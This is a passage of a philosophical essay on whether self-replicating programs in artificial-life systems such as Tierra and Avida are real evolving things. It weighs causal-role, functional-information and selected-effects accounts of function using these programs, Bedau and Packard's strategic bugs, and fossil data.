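Defenders of computer-generated life have most often told Olson that the organisms are abstract patterns of information. He replies that abstract patterns cannot change, whereas living things grow and die, so no abstract pattern is alive. Corrupting one copy of a program, for example, changes that copy but not the program its author copyrighted, which still runs properly elsewhere. Olson adds that an elephant also embodies many patterns of information. If such patterns were organisms, there would be an informational elephant as well as the physical one. And if every informational elephant comes with a physical elephant, an informational organism in a computer should come with a physical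 organism too.

Olson makes a similar argument about electronic processes. An elephant's metabolism is at least as complex as any process in a computer. If complex processes were organisms, the metabolism would be a second elephant, distinct from the animal it keeps alive. Metabolism also cannot occur without a material animal. So a living process in a computer, like a living pattern, would require a living material object.

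Olson imagines this object as something spidery, made of bits of metal and silicon, which one could see by opening the computer. It could move only by taking in more hardware or giving some up, and it would die when the program stopped, "leaving behind a wiry corpse". He finds this picture strange but thinks it is the most defensible of the options. Chemical activity unites lifeless atoms into a bacterium, and he does not rule out that similarly complex electrical activity could do something similar.

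The remaining possibility is that the organisms inhabit another world. The artificial-life researcher Steen Rasmussen wrote of a second reality inside the computer, as real to its inhabitants as ours is to us. Olson compares this with supposing that Tolkien created a planet of hobbits by writing about one. Unlike a novel, a program yields a definite result for any starting conditions, whereas Conan Doyle left no way to work out what Sherlock Holmes would have done in a case he never wrote. But added detail doesn't make a description more likely to be true of anything, and may make it less likely, because the description can be wrong in more ways. Anyone who believes in the programmer's world but not in Tolkien's therefore needs some other reason.

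These arguments are persuasive about abstract patterns and other worlds, but premise (1) does not require a creature made of metal and silicon. Olson moves from processes to material objects because, if processes could be alive, an elephant's metabolism would be a second living elephant. Somebody who claims only that certain electrical states produce others like themselves avoids this problem, because they have not called anything alive. The best candidate for an evolved program is a particular arrangement of states in particular memory cells at a particular time. Such an arrangement has a location and can change, unlike an abstract pattern. It can also come into existence where the matter was already present, which a piece of silicon cannot do, and an evolved program must be able to do this if copying it moves no silicon.

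### A pattern that causes more of its kind

The philosopher Brian Keeley defended this kind of physical view in writing about a system modelled on Tierra. Olson quotes him as saying that the system's lifelike behaviour comes from its physical properties and not its computational ones, because a computer is "a very down-to-earth physical system, a machine". But every computer is physical, including the one that simulates the planets. Keeley's point supports the view only if the physical events in Tierra include the events that matter for evolution.

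Ray's 45-instruction parasite can be specified in 225 bits, since five bits are enough to pick out each of the 32 available instructions. Suppose a region of memory near a host holds this arrangement of bits, and another region later holds the same arrangement. If the first region had held random bits, the second would almost certainly have held something else. If the first had held a slightly different parasite that still worked, the second would usually have held that variant. So the arrangement in the second region depends on the arrangement in the first, whether or not anyone calls the bits instructions or numbers. This dependence also holds when nobody is watching. Hayles recounts in *Narratives of Artificial Life* that Ray left Tierra running overnight and found in the morning that a whole ecology had evolved.

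Dorin would deny that this is enough. He accepts that a program exists physically as the settings of switches, but holds that its instructions are connected only by logical rules for interpreting code, so that its components are "not causally connected". He is right that the connections depend little on physical closeness, since a program can keep its organisation when it moves to other memory locations. But once Tierra is running, its rules also exist physically, in the memory that holds the simulator's code and in the circuits that execute it. If a mutation changes the template after the parasite's call, different electrical events follow. The logical connection between the call and the host's copying loop describes this causal connection.

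Saying that the machine computes because engineers built it to compute would not help show that the programs are real. Their reality would then depend on what the machine is for, but the argument is supposed to establish functions without assuming them. The test with the parasite relies only on which physical states cause which others.

Hayles raises a different doubt, about the stories people tell of such systems. At the physical level, she writes, Tierra consists of changing magnetic polarities, and the user sees bar graphs of how many programs there are of each length. The struggles and strategies appear when people study the code and describe it in biological terms. A promotional video even showed the programs with bodies like stylised ants. Much of this is interpretation, and "parasite" may suggest more than is true of a program with 45 instructions. But Ray's populations would have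 risen and fallen just as they did if he had later called the parasites "type 45", because that cycle depends on which code can get itself copied.

### Talbott and Adami

The writer Stephen Talbott argued in The New Atlantis in 2007 that research on digital organisms describes evolution in which no thing evolves. Someone could write the data structures on a blackboard and work out the changes by hand, he said, and nobody would claim to have discovered how chalk evolves. He added that a running program moves through memory banks and registers in a way that is almost impossible to trace, and that anyone who did trace it would find no connected, organised piece of matter to call an organism.

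The blackboard example is weaker than it seems, because texts copied by hand can have real ancestors even though the ink does not evolve. For centuries, scribes copied manuscripts and made mistakes, which later scribes copied in turn. Scholars use these shared errors to work out which manuscripts descend from which. The scribes were observers, but they contributed to this descent by copying, and it does not depend on anyone regarding one manuscript as the ancestor of another. People who copied programs in chalk would play the same role, and a computer copies programs without them.

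Talbott's point about scattered memory counts against Olson's spidery object, which has to be a unified piece of matter. It is a weaker objection to an arrangement of states, whose parts can be far apart as long as they work together. It also doesn't matter much that a person would struggle to trace those parts, because the machine has to keep track of them to run the program.

In *Digital Evolution?*, Talbott (2008) quotes a reply from Christoph Adami, a physicist who helped to develop the software. Adami accused Talbott of romanticism and said that the business of science is to make predictions, not to "elucidate the character of real things". This does not help to defend premise (1), because a scientist could make excellent predictions by treating the programs as organisms even if the programs were a convenient fiction.

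Adami's other remark, that digital organisms are as real as computer viruses, is more helpful. Talbott agrees that the word "virus" refers to something connected with the physical states of real machines. He then asks what evolves when viruses evolve. It might be the skill of malicious programmers, the design of anti-virus software or the habits of users. This is a good question about viruses, because people keep rewriting them. Nobody rewrites the programs during a run of Tierra or Avida, so the answer there can be more precise. The thing that evolves is a population of arrangements in memory, each produced by earlier ones.

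Much of Talbott's case is about a different question, whether such systems reveal anything about how eyes or wings evolved. He complains that their parameters don't correspond to anything measured in living organisms. This may be a serious fault in a model, but a population can evolve without resembling any other.

### Who decides what counts as one organism

Anyone who speaks of a population has already divided the contents of memory into individuals. Henz and Misra's *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Life Forms* shows how much may depend on this step. It describes a system whose state consists of six strings of bits: 00101, 00101, 10101, 010, 0100 and 10100. An observer can count each string as an entity, which gives six, or each pair of strings that begin with the same three bits, which gives three.

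The observer also has to decide how much an entity can change and still be the same entity, and how far an offspring can differ from its parent. A generous limit hides the variation on which selection works, while a strict one makes it hard to recognise any parents and offspring. Henz and Misra let the observer decide what caused what without examining the system's inner workings, which they admit can lead to false positives. For example, an observer could invent a line of descent by ignoring an entity in the early states and noticing it later.

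The observer's choices do not guarantee that evolution will be found, which counts against the view that digital evolution is in the eye of the beholder. Henz and Misra apply their scheme to Langton's loops, which are patterns on a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. With suitable definitions, the loops reproduce. A loop splits at step 127, and by step 151 the offspring has the same shape as the original. But the loops show no heritable mutations, so the observer cannot establish natural selection among them. Another researcher had to design a different system, Evoloops, to get heritable variation.

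Most of the false positives would also disappear if the observer's reading had to match the actual causes. Lenski and colleagues traced the ancestry of their EQU program through recorded births rather than inferring it from resemblance. In each birth, one program's code produced another's.

Biologists have to make similar choices. Henz and Misra mention mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, which one can regard as organisms that replicate down the maternal line. A lichen can be counted as one organism or as a partnership of several, depending on the purpose. The boundaries in Tierra and Avida are fairly clear by comparison, since each program has memory that no other program can write to. Ray and Avida's designers drew these boundaries, but the running computer enforces them whether or not anyone counts the programs.

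It is still sometimes unclear what counts as a single organism. A parasite uses its host's copying loop, so one could ask whether the loop is temporarily part of the parasite. Ray's social programs replicate only in groups, so one might count the group as the organism. One could even describe all the programs as a single program, Tierra, that keeps altering a long list of numbers. Similar questions arise in biology, where an ant colony is a unit for some purposes, and any animal is also a great many molecules. The choice of unit affects which thing has a given trait, but not whether code in one part of memory led to the same code in another.

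### Evolution without life

Robert Pennock, a philosopher who worked on the 2003 Avida experiment, argues that Avida is an instance of evolution, not a model of it, because copying, variation and selection really occur there. He and his co-authors cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that evolution will occur wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, Dennett adds that the power of this process comes from its logical structure and not from the materials involved, so long as the materials allow the steps to take place. Talbott objects, correctly, that a logical structure by itself is not the evolution of anything. But Dennett's proviso about the materials already meets the objection, because a machine that carries out the procedure can contain things that evolve, even though the procedure on paper does not.

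Pennock is also inclined to think that digital organisms are alive. He says researchers can show that they have more and more of the features biologists require for life, although on metabolism he concedes "maybe not quite yet". This is a separate claim, and it could be false even if the programs do evolve. Dorin points out that a mule is certainly alive but cannot reproduce, and so could never evolve. He also denies that replication and the capacity to evolve are enough for life, and concludes that the programs in Tierra are not alive even within their own environment. One can accept all of this and still hold that the programs have ancestors. Strong artificial life also assumes that the right computation would be sufficient for life, which Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, calls a matter of faith. But researchers can check whether one stretch of code produced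 another by looking at the record of births.

Premise (1) is therefore easier to defend than strong artificial life, but it establishes much less. Manuscripts are also real things with ancestors. A scribe's error may appear in every later copy of a text, but nobody thinks it has a function merely because it was passed on.

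## What measuring a program's parts can and cannot show

Unlike a scribe's error, an instruction in a copying loop helps to produce the next copy. The causal-role account bases functions on such contributions. Researchers can look for these contributions in a running program without knowing anything about its ancestors, so evolved programs might have functions on this account even if nobody could establish premise (2), the claim about what traits did in earlier generations.

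### Cummins's definition

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that naming a part's function explains how a larger system does something. Many philosophers had assumed that it explains why the part is there. One of his examples is an assembly line, which can make a product because each worker can do a simpler task and the tasks are done in a certain order. A worker's function on the line is whichever of the worker's many abilities helps explain how the line makes the product.

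In general, the function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do F, relative to an analysis of *s*'s capacity to do G, if two conditions hold:

- *x* is capable of doing F in *s*.
- The analysis adequately explains how *s* can do G, partly by appealing to *x*'s capacity to do F.

The unrolled copying loop that evolved in Tierra fits this definition well. The system is the program, and the capacity is copying itself. The loop keeps a count of the instructions left to copy, and one instruction lowers that count by one by flipping its last bit. The loop stops in the right place only if the count falls at the right rate. Relative to this analysis, the instruction's function is to lower the count. In Ray's handwritten ancestor, the same instruction helps make the number 4. Cummins notes that stirring likewise has different functions in different recipes.

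An instruction can also have several functions in one program. In Avida's EQU operation, which marks the places where two strings agree, two later steps use the result of the first NAND step. Relative to EQU, the first NAND instruction's function is to supply that result. If the program also outputs the result to earn the reward for NAND, the instruction's function relative to NAND is to produce the answer. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, a study of Avida, similarly distinguishes the instructions a program needs to replicate from those it needs for operations such as addition.

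Replacing instructions one at a time, as Lenski and colleagues did, can miss contributions from redundant code, but Cummins's definition still counts them as functions. He points out that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood even though his right kidney could do the job alone.

The definition may seem to allow too many functions. For example, each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, the sounds combine into a general noise, and the heart's beating explains why the noise throbs. Cummins accepts this analysis but thinks it has little point. He values an analysis more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the explanation depends more on how the parts are organised. Analysing EQU into NAND steps is valuable by this standard, since no single step can determine whether two strings agree. There is little value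 in analysing a program's capacity to fill 60 places in memory, because each instruction fills one place and the instructions could be in any order.

Cummins admits that this standard has no cut-off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* discusses a piece of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. Cummins can say that an analysis of the pipe would be uninteresting, because blocking the flow is hardly simpler than controlling it. That is a reason not to mention the dirt's function, but less clearly a reason to deny that it has one.

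### Functional information

Whereas Cummins's definition is about the parts of a system, functional information is a number for the whole. It measures how rare an ability is among all the ways the system could have been arranged. The biologist Jack Szostak proposed it for molecules such as RNA, and Hazen and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, extended it to Avida. The formula is

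I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

where F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a chosen task at least to degree E. Suppose 1 in 1,024 sequences of a certain length performs the task. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the value is 10 bits. If only 1 in 1,048,576 performs it twice as well, reaching that higher standard takes 20 bits. The value is zero when every sequence meets the standard and highest when only one does. If no sequence can perform the task at all, the value is undefined.

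Hazen and colleagues applied the formula to Avida by generating random programs, typically ten million, each between 100 and 500 instructions long. About one in a thousand could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation, which corresponds to roughly 10 bits. The fraction was smaller for shorter programs, and no program of four instructions or fewer could perform any.

They then measured degree by counting how many times a program performed a given operation. For NAND in programs of 300 instructions, functional information rose smoothly between 2 and 48 executions, but it jumped between 48 and 49 and again between 58 and 59. These jumps appeared every time they repeated the experiment. Above 73 executions there were only isolated programs, at counts that varied from one repetition to the next. For addition, they generated a million programs at each of four lengths, and the first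 large jump came later in longer programs:

| Program length | Executions of addition at the first large jump |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19 |
| 200 | 39 |
| 300 | 59 |
| 500 | 69 |

Hazen and colleagues suggest that the random programs contain several unrelated kinds of solution, each with its own maximum number of executions. When the required number passes one kind's maximum, all the programs of that kind stop qualifying at once, so the fraction that qualifies drops suddenly. Avida's language allows such alternatives, since one way of subtracting takes five instructions and an unrelated way takes ten. For comparison, the researchers counted how often the digit 1 appears in random strings of 100 digits, and that curve had no jumps.

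None of these programs had evolved. A random program that performs NAND forty times has the same functional information for that task as an evolved program of the same length that also performs it forty times. The measure therefore cannot show whether a trait exists because of what it did in the program's ancestors.

Using the formula also requires somebody to choose the task and the scale. Hazen and colleagues considered three scales for Avida: how often a program performs one operation, how many operations it performs in total, and how many different ones it can perform. They also suggest applying the formula to sand. Wind blows sand into ripples, the ripples make the air turbulent, and the turbulence dissipates energy, so one could calculate what fraction of all arrangements of the grains would dissipate at least as much. The calculation makes sense even if sand has no purpose.

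In *Evolution of biological complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) equate a genome's complexity with the amount of information it stores about its environment. Researchers can estimate this from a population that has already adapted, without naming a task. The less the instruction at a position varies across the population, the more that position adds to the total. A position where any instruction would do adds nothing.

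The two measures diverge if an experimenter stops rewarding EQU. A program that could perform EQU still can, so its functional information for EQU stays the same. But its EQU code no longer reflects anything that matters in its environment. Mutations will accumulate in code used only for EQU, so the estimate from the population will fall.

The measures are still closely related. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) describes functional information as a coarse-grained form of the information content of sequences. One of its examples is an HIV enzyme whose functional information falls when patients take antiviral drugs and rises again as the virus becomes resistant. The measures should roughly agree when survival depends on the chosen task. Adami and colleagues do not have to choose a task because their measure already reflects whatever helps programs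 persist and multiply.

### A proposed law

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Wong, Hazen and colleagues proposed that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They call this the "law of increasing functional information" and apply it to physical and symbolic systems as well as living ones. Functional information can rise because the range of possible configurations expands or because selection requires a higher degree of function.

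Part of this law follows from the definition of functional information. With a fixed range of configurations, raising the standard can never increase the fraction that meets it, so functional information cannot fall as performance improves. Whether variation will keep supplying better performers is an empirical question. The law concerns functional information "with respect to the selected function", so it assumes that selection is for a function, which someone who doubts that programs have functions would dispute.

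Later work has mostly extended the proposal. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) links it to the direction of time in evolution. *A new perspective on tumor progression* (2024) applies it to tumours, where selection may favour growth that harms the patient. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* (2025) adopted the phrase "selection for function" but warned that the word "function" may mislead. The warning is justified, because a tumour can become better at persisting even if its growth is not for anything in the sense that a heart is for pumping.

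*Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* (2026) describes functional information as a system's ability to maintain its integrity and execute functions. This differs from the idea in the formula, which applies just as well to ripples of sand. It is closer to the organisational account, according to which functions belong to systems that maintain themselves.

### Which capacity matters

Once someone has chosen a system and a capacity, what each part contributes is a matter of fact. A researcher can choose to ask about EQU or replication, but the machine's behaviour determines whether a given instruction contributes to it. This is unlike Searle's paperweight, which is a paperweight only because someone uses or regards it as one.

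If someone asks what the instruction is *for* without naming a capacity, the answer depends on what researchers want to explain, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Cummins. On this reading, neither pumping nor thumping is the heart's real function in any absolute sense. Under the causal-role account, then, the parts of evolved programs make many contributions that don't depend on an observer, but singling out one of them as the function does.

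Many philosophers try to remove this choice by fixing the capacity as survival and reproduction. In *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, Kingma says that causal-role accounts specify biological functions this way. She prefers inclusive fitness, which also covers a soldier ant that helps its queen to reproduce. The proposal suits digital organisms well because they replicate whether or not anyone is watching, and an ability lasts in the population only if programs that have it get copied. On this view, code for EQU has a function while performing EQU brings the program extra processor time, and loses that function if the reward stops and the code does nothing else useful.

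Cummins would object to that last result. He imagines pigeons with no serious predators and plenty of food, for whom flying has become a waste of energy, and thinks we would still say their wings have the function of enabling flight. This is plausible for wings, but less so for EQU code in a population that no longer gains anything from EQU, because one could reasonably call that code a useless leftover.

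His other objection is harder to answer. If contributions to survival are functions because survival is the organism's own function, that claim needs explaining too. If biologists just call such contributions functions, we still don't know why they do. A defender could reply that reproduction is special because it explains why there are so many programs with these parts. This is a good reply, but it relies on what the parts did in earlier generations, and the causal-role account was supposed to work without that history.

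Specifying the capacity also doesn't settle whose reproduction counts. In Tierra, a host's copying loop helps both the host and its parasites reproduce, so the loop's functions depend on where one draws the boundaries of the organism.

The proposal also treats seemingly accidental effects as functions. Cummins mentions that adrenalin speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, although this is not the function of secreting it. Similarly, the first parasite's call reached a neighbour's copying code by luck, but under the proposal, reaching that code was already the call's function.

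Kingma considers the OncoMouse, which people engineered to develop cancer for research. Laboratories keep breeding only the lines that get tumours, so she concludes that the tumours contribute to inclusive fitness, even though they seem to reduce the animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. Reproduction can therefore determine which effects count as functions, whether or not they are good for the animal.

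### A broken copying loop

Suppose a mutation disables the instruction that lowers the count in the ancestor's copying loop. The count never reaches zero, so the loop never ends and the program never divides. It is natural to say that the loop has malfunctioned, meaning that it is supposed to copy the program and can't.

Under Cummins's definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it, so a broken loop that can no longer produce a complete offspring doesn't have that function. The same is true of the jump that Ray labelled "junk" in the unrolled loop. Functional information can't distinguish failure to perform a function from the absence of one either. If the task is to produce a complete offspring, a program with a broken loop scores no better than a random string that does nothing.

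Cummins accepts that a part that loses the relevant capacity loses its function. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Davies makes the stronger claim that "natural traits cannot malfunction". In his view, people call a part defective because similar parts have led them to expect it to do something. Programmers have such expectations of loops. But if Davies is right, a heart that has stopped pumping isn't malfunctioning either, which most doctors would find hard to accept.

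Amundson and Lauder's less drastic reply is that anatomists can recognise a deformed heart as a heart by its structure and its common ancestry with other hearts, without mentioning what it does. The broken loop is even easier to classify, since researchers can compare it with its parent's loop instruction by instruction. The comparison shows that it is a copying loop of a certain lineage, but not that it is supposed to copy anything.

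The philosopher Christopher Boorse adds a statistical standard. As Kingma explains it, a part's normal function is its typical contribution to survival and reproduction within a reference class, and a part is dysfunctional if it contributes less than that. If nearly all the loops in a population copy successfully, one that doesn't is dysfunctional. But the result depends on the choice of class. In Kingma's example, deaf people count as healthy or ill depending on whether they form a class of their own. Likewise, Tierra's 45-instruction parasites, which lack a copying loop, are damaged compared with the ancestor but normal compared with each other.

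Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explaining how bodies and brains operate requires a notion of normal function, which Cummins's original definition doesn't provide. She thinks normal functions can help explain this even if they depend on past selection. On a selected-effects account, the broken loop still has the function of copying if selection favoured earlier loops because they copied.

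## Whether traits were selected for what they do

Selection may favour a copying loop because it copies, but code can also spread for reasons unrelated to what it does. Premise (2) is that some traits of evolved programs exist because of what they did in the programs' ancestors. The runs of Tierra and Avida provide evidence about this. Premise (3), that any trait with such a history has a function, is a philosophical claim, and its critics reject it for hearts as well as programs.

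### Wright, Millikan and Neander

Godfrey-Smith (1993) writes in *Functions* that a 1973 article by Larry Wright changed the direction of the debate, and that much later work refines its idea, whether or not the writers see it that way. On Wright's definition, X is for Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X being there. This is the definition that Searle's dilemma targets.

The word "because" causes trouble here. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that Wright did not take "because X does Z" to mean "because things like X have done Z in the past". She complains that he never explains how a truth about what hearts do now could cause hearts to be there now. Her own definition refers only to the past. Roughly, a thing has the *proper function* of doing F if three conditions hold:

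- It is a copy of earlier things, or a copy of a copy.
- Those earlier things did F, partly because of properties that it has copied from them.
- It exists because they did F.

A second clause of Millikan's definition covers things produced by something that already has a function, including many artefacts. Ray's handwritten copying loop had no ancestors, so it would get its first function this way. The definition also applies to words and customs, so it doesn't require something to be alive to have a function.

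*Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. This definition also requires variation, because selection needs alternatives that do less well. Suppose every program in a population had the same copying loop and no mutation ever altered it. Later loops would exist because earlier ones copied, which satisfies Millikan's rough conditions. But the loop would not meet Neander's definition, because selection would never have favoured it over an alternative.

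A trait therefore passes the stricter test only if it was copied from ancestors and outlasted its rivals because of some effect it had.

### The call, the loop and EQU

The call in Tierra's 45-instruction parasite counts as selected for what it does after the first few generations. Parasites copy the call into their offspring, and those with mutated calls that reach no host code leave no descendants. The population cycles Ray observed support this explanation, since parasites died out locally when hosts became too scarce for their calls to succeed.

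The call's exact function is harder to state. One could say that the function changed from reaching the program's own copying code, as in the ancestor, to reaching a neighbour's, or that it was always to reach copying code, wherever that was. Selection among parasites can't settle which description is right, because whenever a parasite's call reaches copying code, that code is a neighbour's. On either description, the call exists because of something it did in earlier parasites, which is all that premise (2) requires.

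The evidence is weaker for the unrolled copying loop. Faster copying usually means more offspring, so selection very likely favoured the unrolling for its speed. But Ray examined the program only at the end of the run, so nobody knows what its rivals were like when the loop appeared. The repeated steps might have spread at first in a program that was succeeding for another reason, such as its doubled memory request. A contest between this program and a version with an ordinary loop would show whether selection favours unrolling now, but not why it spread.

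EQU is the best-documented case. Lenski and colleagues traced the code for EQU through recorded births, and the programs competing with those that had it included some that had lost EQU. The first program in that lineage to perform EQU lost AND but still ran at about eight times its parent's rate. In most of the populations where EQU evolved, the mutation that produced it was beneficial only because EQU was rewarded, so the mutation is very unlikely to have spread because of some other improvement.

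### Neutral instructions

Suppose the first program to perform EQU also contained an instruction that changes a register no other instruction reads. The program's descendants inherit this instruction along with the EQU code, and eventually every program in the population may have it. The instruction has a long line of ancestors, like the scribe's error, but nothing it did explains why it is common. It spread only because it was in the same program as something useful, which biologists call hitchhiking.

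Hitchhiking is easy in Avida because an offspring inherits its whole program from one parent. Neutral changes are also common, and made up nearly half of the steps that led to EQU in the traced lineage. Assigning a function to every instruction that survived would therefore greatly overcount functions. Lenski and colleagues' method of replacing instructions one at a time helps to identify hitchhikers, since replacing a hitchhiker should not change which operations the program performs or how fast it replicates.

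This test shows only what an instruction does in the program tested, while premise (2) is about ancestors. Biologists face the same difficulty with fossils. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) discusses the theory that feathers first evolved to keep dinosaurs warm, happened to be useful for flight, and only much later changed shape in ways that suited flight. Palaeontologists have to infer this from the shapes of fossils because they cannot remove the feathers from an early dinosaur and count its offspring.

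Avida researchers can rerun any ancestor they have recorded, reverse a mutation or cancel a reward, and measure how fast the program replicates. They can trace descent from the record of births and use these reruns to test whether a trait's effect made the program replicate faster. In Tierra, a parasite's success depends on its neighbours, so researchers would also have to restore the population around it.

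### Counting the uses of a gene

A decade before the EQU experiment, Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, proposed a way to detect such histories across a whole population. They tried it on simulated creatures called strategic bugs, which live on a grid of 128 by 128 sites where lumps of food appear at random places. A bug senses the food at its own site and the four adjacent ones. It distinguishes four levels of food at each of these five sites, so it can be in 4⁵, or 1,024, situations. For each situation, one gene specifies how far the bug moves, from 0 to 15 steps, and in which of 16 directions.

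Bugs use up food with every step and by staying alive. A bug dies if it runs out of food, but if it collects enough, it reproduces, alone or with a neighbour. Mutations replace some of the moves in its offspring's genes.

Bedau and Packard attached a counter to each gene. It starts at zero and goes up by one whenever the bug is in the situation the gene covers and makes the move the gene specifies. Offspring inherit the count along with the gene, but a mutation resets it to zero. If bugs in one line of descent used a gene once every ten time steps, its count would reach 75 after 750 steps, possibly many generations after the gene arose.

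When a useful gene spreads, many bugs have copies of it, and the usage counts on those copies rise together. On a graph against time, these counts form a rising band, which Bedau and Packard call an activity wave. The wave is steeper when bugs use the gene more often, flattens if they stop using it, and fades as mutations replace the copies.

To turn this into a number, let P(t, u) be the fraction of all genes whose count is at least u at time t. Evolutionary activity is then

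A(t) = −∂P(t, u)/∂u, evaluated at u = u₀

where u₀ is a threshold that few useless genes ever reach. In the published measurements it was 75. Because counts are whole numbers, P falls between u and u + 1 by exactly the fraction of genes whose count is u. So A(t) is in effect the share of genes whose counts are at the threshold at time t. It is positive when recently arisen genes are building up long records of use, and zero when none are.

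Bedau and Packard call behaviour *functional* if it is beneficial, whatever its cause, and *telic*, or goal-directed, if it occurs because it is beneficial, whether or not the organism is aware of a goal. The selected-effects account's idea of function is closer to telic behaviour, so behaviour they call functional need not have a function on that account. A bug with a new gene that happens to move it towards food behaves functionally straight away. Its descendants behave telically if they have the gene because the same move fed their ancestors.

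Bedau and Packard argue that activity waves indicate telic behaviour because moving uses up food. If bugs keep making a move for many generations, it must bring in more food than it uses, or the gene for it would have disappeared. The genes in a wave are therefore present because they are useful.

This argument is good but not conclusive. A harmful gene might survive in a bug whose other genes make up for it. Bedau and Packard reply that such a gene is unlikely to last long enough to join a wave. Their reply works better for genes that do a lot of harm than for genes that do little. Staying put uses no resources for movement, so bugs might use a gene for it many times without gaining or losing much. Sexual reproduction reduces this problem because it mixes the parents' genes, which separates some useless genes from useful ones.

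A long record of use does not by itself show that a trait was selected for what it does. Bedau and Packard suggest attaching counters to the rules of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one fixed set of rules. Waves would form in the counts whenever new local patterns brought new rules into use, even though the rules never vary and no cell has offspring. They accept that some waves may not be telic, and require the persistence behind a telic wave to have some value. The case for the bugs therefore depends on the counts, on inheritance, and on the resources that moving uses up.

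### Removing selection

In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) tested what selection contributes in two systems by running similar populations without it. In one of them, Evita, programs copy themselves on a grid, much as in Avida. Evita has no parasites and no rewards for logical operations, so a program can do better only by copying itself faster.

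The other system was a simpler version of the bugs' world, with food only in small blocks of nine sites. The bugs on a block survived by jumping around a fixed cycle of sites. A cycle of *n* sites could hold at most *n* bugs, so longer cycles supported larger populations, which sent more migrants to other blocks.

For each system, the researchers built a neutral version that matched the rates of reproduction and mutation in a real run but chose at random which individuals reproduced. Genotypes (complete programs or complete sets of genes) still appeared, spread and vanished, but never because of anything they did.

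Each genotype now had a single counter, which went up by one for every time step in which the genotype existed, whether or not anything used it. The same measure therefore works for fossils, which show when a family of organisms existed but not how often its members used their genes. Cumulative activity is the sum of all the counters, which equals the number of genotypes present multiplied by their mean count.

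The neutral versions had more genotypes than the real runs, but their cumulative and mean activity were negligible by comparison. Individual genotypes lasted much longer when their survival depended on what they did. This is strong evidence for a general form of premise (2), but it does not show which part of a program made the difference.

Most of the important improvements in Evita came very early, and the rest of the run was largely random drift among genotypes that copied themselves equally well. Each of these genotypes lasted because it copied itself well, and a slower mutant would have lost out to it, but chance made some more common than others. A long-lived genotype had therefore not necessarily outcompeted all the others.

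Bedau and colleagues also applied the measure to two sets of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. From the Cambrian onwards, both cumulative activity and the number of families in the fossil data increased faster than linearly. Neither artificial system showed any long-term trend. The researchers concluded that the artificial systems lacked something important, which they suspected was the way living things keep creating new niches for one another. They had not tested Tierra, where programs do interact, but conjectured that the same conclusion would hold.

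The biosphere does differ in this way, but the difference has little bearing on whether existing traits have functions. Bedau and Packard had already considered an ecosystem that stops evolving. Its evolutionary activity would fall to zero while its organisms went on living, and presumably their hearts would still be for pumping.

### Broken EQU code

A program may inherit code for EQU but produce the wrong output because one of the necessary instructions has mutated. Like a broken copying loop, this code keeps its function on the selected-effects account, since it descends from code that spread because it performed EQU. On this account, the program has malfunctioning EQU code rather than no EQU code.

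Millikan considers malfunction the main reason to define functions historically. A can opener that won't open cans is still a can opener. She argues that its resemblance to working can openers can't explain this, since driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar. Nor can typical performance, because a mating display might usually fail to attract a mate and still be for attracting one. Similarly, if a burst of mutations broke the EQU code in most of a population, the code would still count as broken even though most organisms had it in that form.

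Malfunction in this sense need not harm the program. The first program to perform EQU could no longer perform AND. If selection had favoured the code for AND, that code was malfunctioning, even though the program ran much faster than its parent.

The account must also allow traits to lose their functions. Suppose the experimenters stop rewarding EQU, and mutations accumulate in the code used only for EQU. If past selection were enough to give a trait a function permanently, the remains of this code would still have the function of performing EQU, however much they had decayed.

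Some versions of the account count only recent selection. García-Valdecasas and Deacon explain that the philosopher Paul Griffiths requires a trait to have contributed to fitness within the time a useless trait would take to start decaying. Under this rule, code that broke just after the reward ended would be malfunctioning, and code that survived by luck long afterwards would be a leftover without a function. The boundary is vague, but researchers could estimate it by measuring how quickly unrewarded EQU code decays.

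### When a new mutation gains a function

The first program to perform EQU had no ancestor that performed it, so its code did not yet have the function of performing EQU, even though it worked correctly and was very useful. Bedau and Packard would call its behaviour functional but not telic.

Under Millikan's rough conditions, the function might begin with this program's first offspring, whose code was copied from code that had performed EQU. But the parent could have replicated without EQU, only more slowly, so EQU explains the offspring's timing better than its existence. If a function requires selection between rivals, it begins only when programs with EQU start to displace programs without it. With an eightfold advantage, this would not take many generations, though the start could not be traced to a single birth.

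The harmful mutation that occurred just before EQU appeared initially survived, but not because it did anything useful. Once the next mutation produced EQU, the earlier one spread and gained a function as part of the EQU code, though it had not itself changed.

Two identical pieces of code can differ in function because one is older. This may seem odd, but Millikan accepts a more extreme case. She holds that if scattered molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would not have the function of pumping blood. She compares such a heart to fool's gold, which has many of the signs of gold without being gold. She adds that in the real world nothing remotely as complex and well organised for survival arises without the right history, so such organisation is a reliable sign of a function.

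Simple abilities in Avida are less reliable signs of selection than complex ones, since some of Hazen and colleagues' random programs had them without any ancestors. A random program that performed all nine operations and also replicated would be vastly rarer. But researchers may need the record of births to tell whether a short piece of code that performs NAND was selected for that ability or has it by chance.

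### Causes or effects

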